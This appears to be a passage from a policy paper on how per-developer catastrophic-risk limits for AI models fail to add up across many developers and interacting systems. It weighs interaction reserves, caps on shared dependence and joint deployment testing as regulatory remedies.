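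Even if every limit were a number, the total would grow with the number of models. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter say they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, and they warn that the Act's threshold for computing power may soon cover hundreds of models. If each model had an ES limit of 1,000 deaths, the limits would add up to 15,000 deaths for 15 models and 300,000 for 300 models, even though nobody had decided that the larger total was acceptable.

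The code covers models and not whole AI systems, but its preamble says that developers should consider other software that may incorporate their model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. It also encourages them to share evaluation methods and information. A developer could therefore include some interactions in its assessment, but two developers might both count the same interaction, or each might leave it to the other.

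American state law is similar. The definitions of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, described earlier, concern what one developer's model contributes to an incident and contain no probability that a regulator could add across developers. Companies' own safety frameworks can't fill the gap, because each binds only the company that wrote it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists separate frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

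A proposal by Touzet and colleagues comes closer to a collective limit. Developers would model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with thresholds for the risk society is willing to tolerate. But Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how to share responsibility and how much risk to tolerate. If regulators compared each developer separately with the same threshold, the total risk would still depend on the number of developers.

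### Three ways to cover the gap

A regulator could hold back part of the total limit as a reserve for interaction. If the reserve is at least the ES of the interaction loss, then subadditivity restores the guarantee:

ρ(total harm) ≤ sum of the limits + reserve

For A and B, with limits of 100 each, a reserve of 1,000 would be enough. But choosing the reserve requires knowing the interaction loss. A standard margin would be easy to administer but could be far too small. For example, a 20% margin on the two limits is 40. That is enough for an interaction loss of 10,000 only if its probability is at most 1 in 25,000, and here it is 1 in 1,000. If society's total limit were 500, no reserve would be enough, so the regulator would have to prevent the interaction.

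Limits on shared dependence would instead cap how many important services may rely on the same model, cloud provider or password store. Banks have long worried about this kind of concentration, and Tasche proposes measuring it by dividing the risk of the total by the sum of the separate risks. For the fleet of 1,000 agents in an earlier section, this ratio is 1 if the agents share a common shock and about 0.04 if their shocks are independent. For A and B, it is almost 5.5. A ratio above 1 proves there is an interaction, but a ratio of 1 or less doesn't rule one out.

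Such caps would reduce common shocks, and unlike a reserve, they can be set without estimating a catastrophe's probability. But they could make interactions between systems worse. Two copies of A that always fail together have an ES of only 200, so forcing a hospital to replace one with B would more than quintuple its risk. Different suppliers' models also make many of the same mistakes, so a cap on each supplier's share may add less independence than it appears to.

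Assessing whole deployments deals with interaction most directly. A bank that connects A to B would have to test them together and keep the ES of the combined harm within a limit. This seems the best option where one organization controls all the systems, because it can run the joint tests and disconnect B if the results are bad. The tests would be expensive, and the bank would have to repeat them whenever either developer updated its model. They also wouldn't cover agents from different companies that meet on an open market, because no single operator could submit that combination for assessment. The regulator would have to run those joint tests itself, or hold a reserve for harm it couldn't measure.
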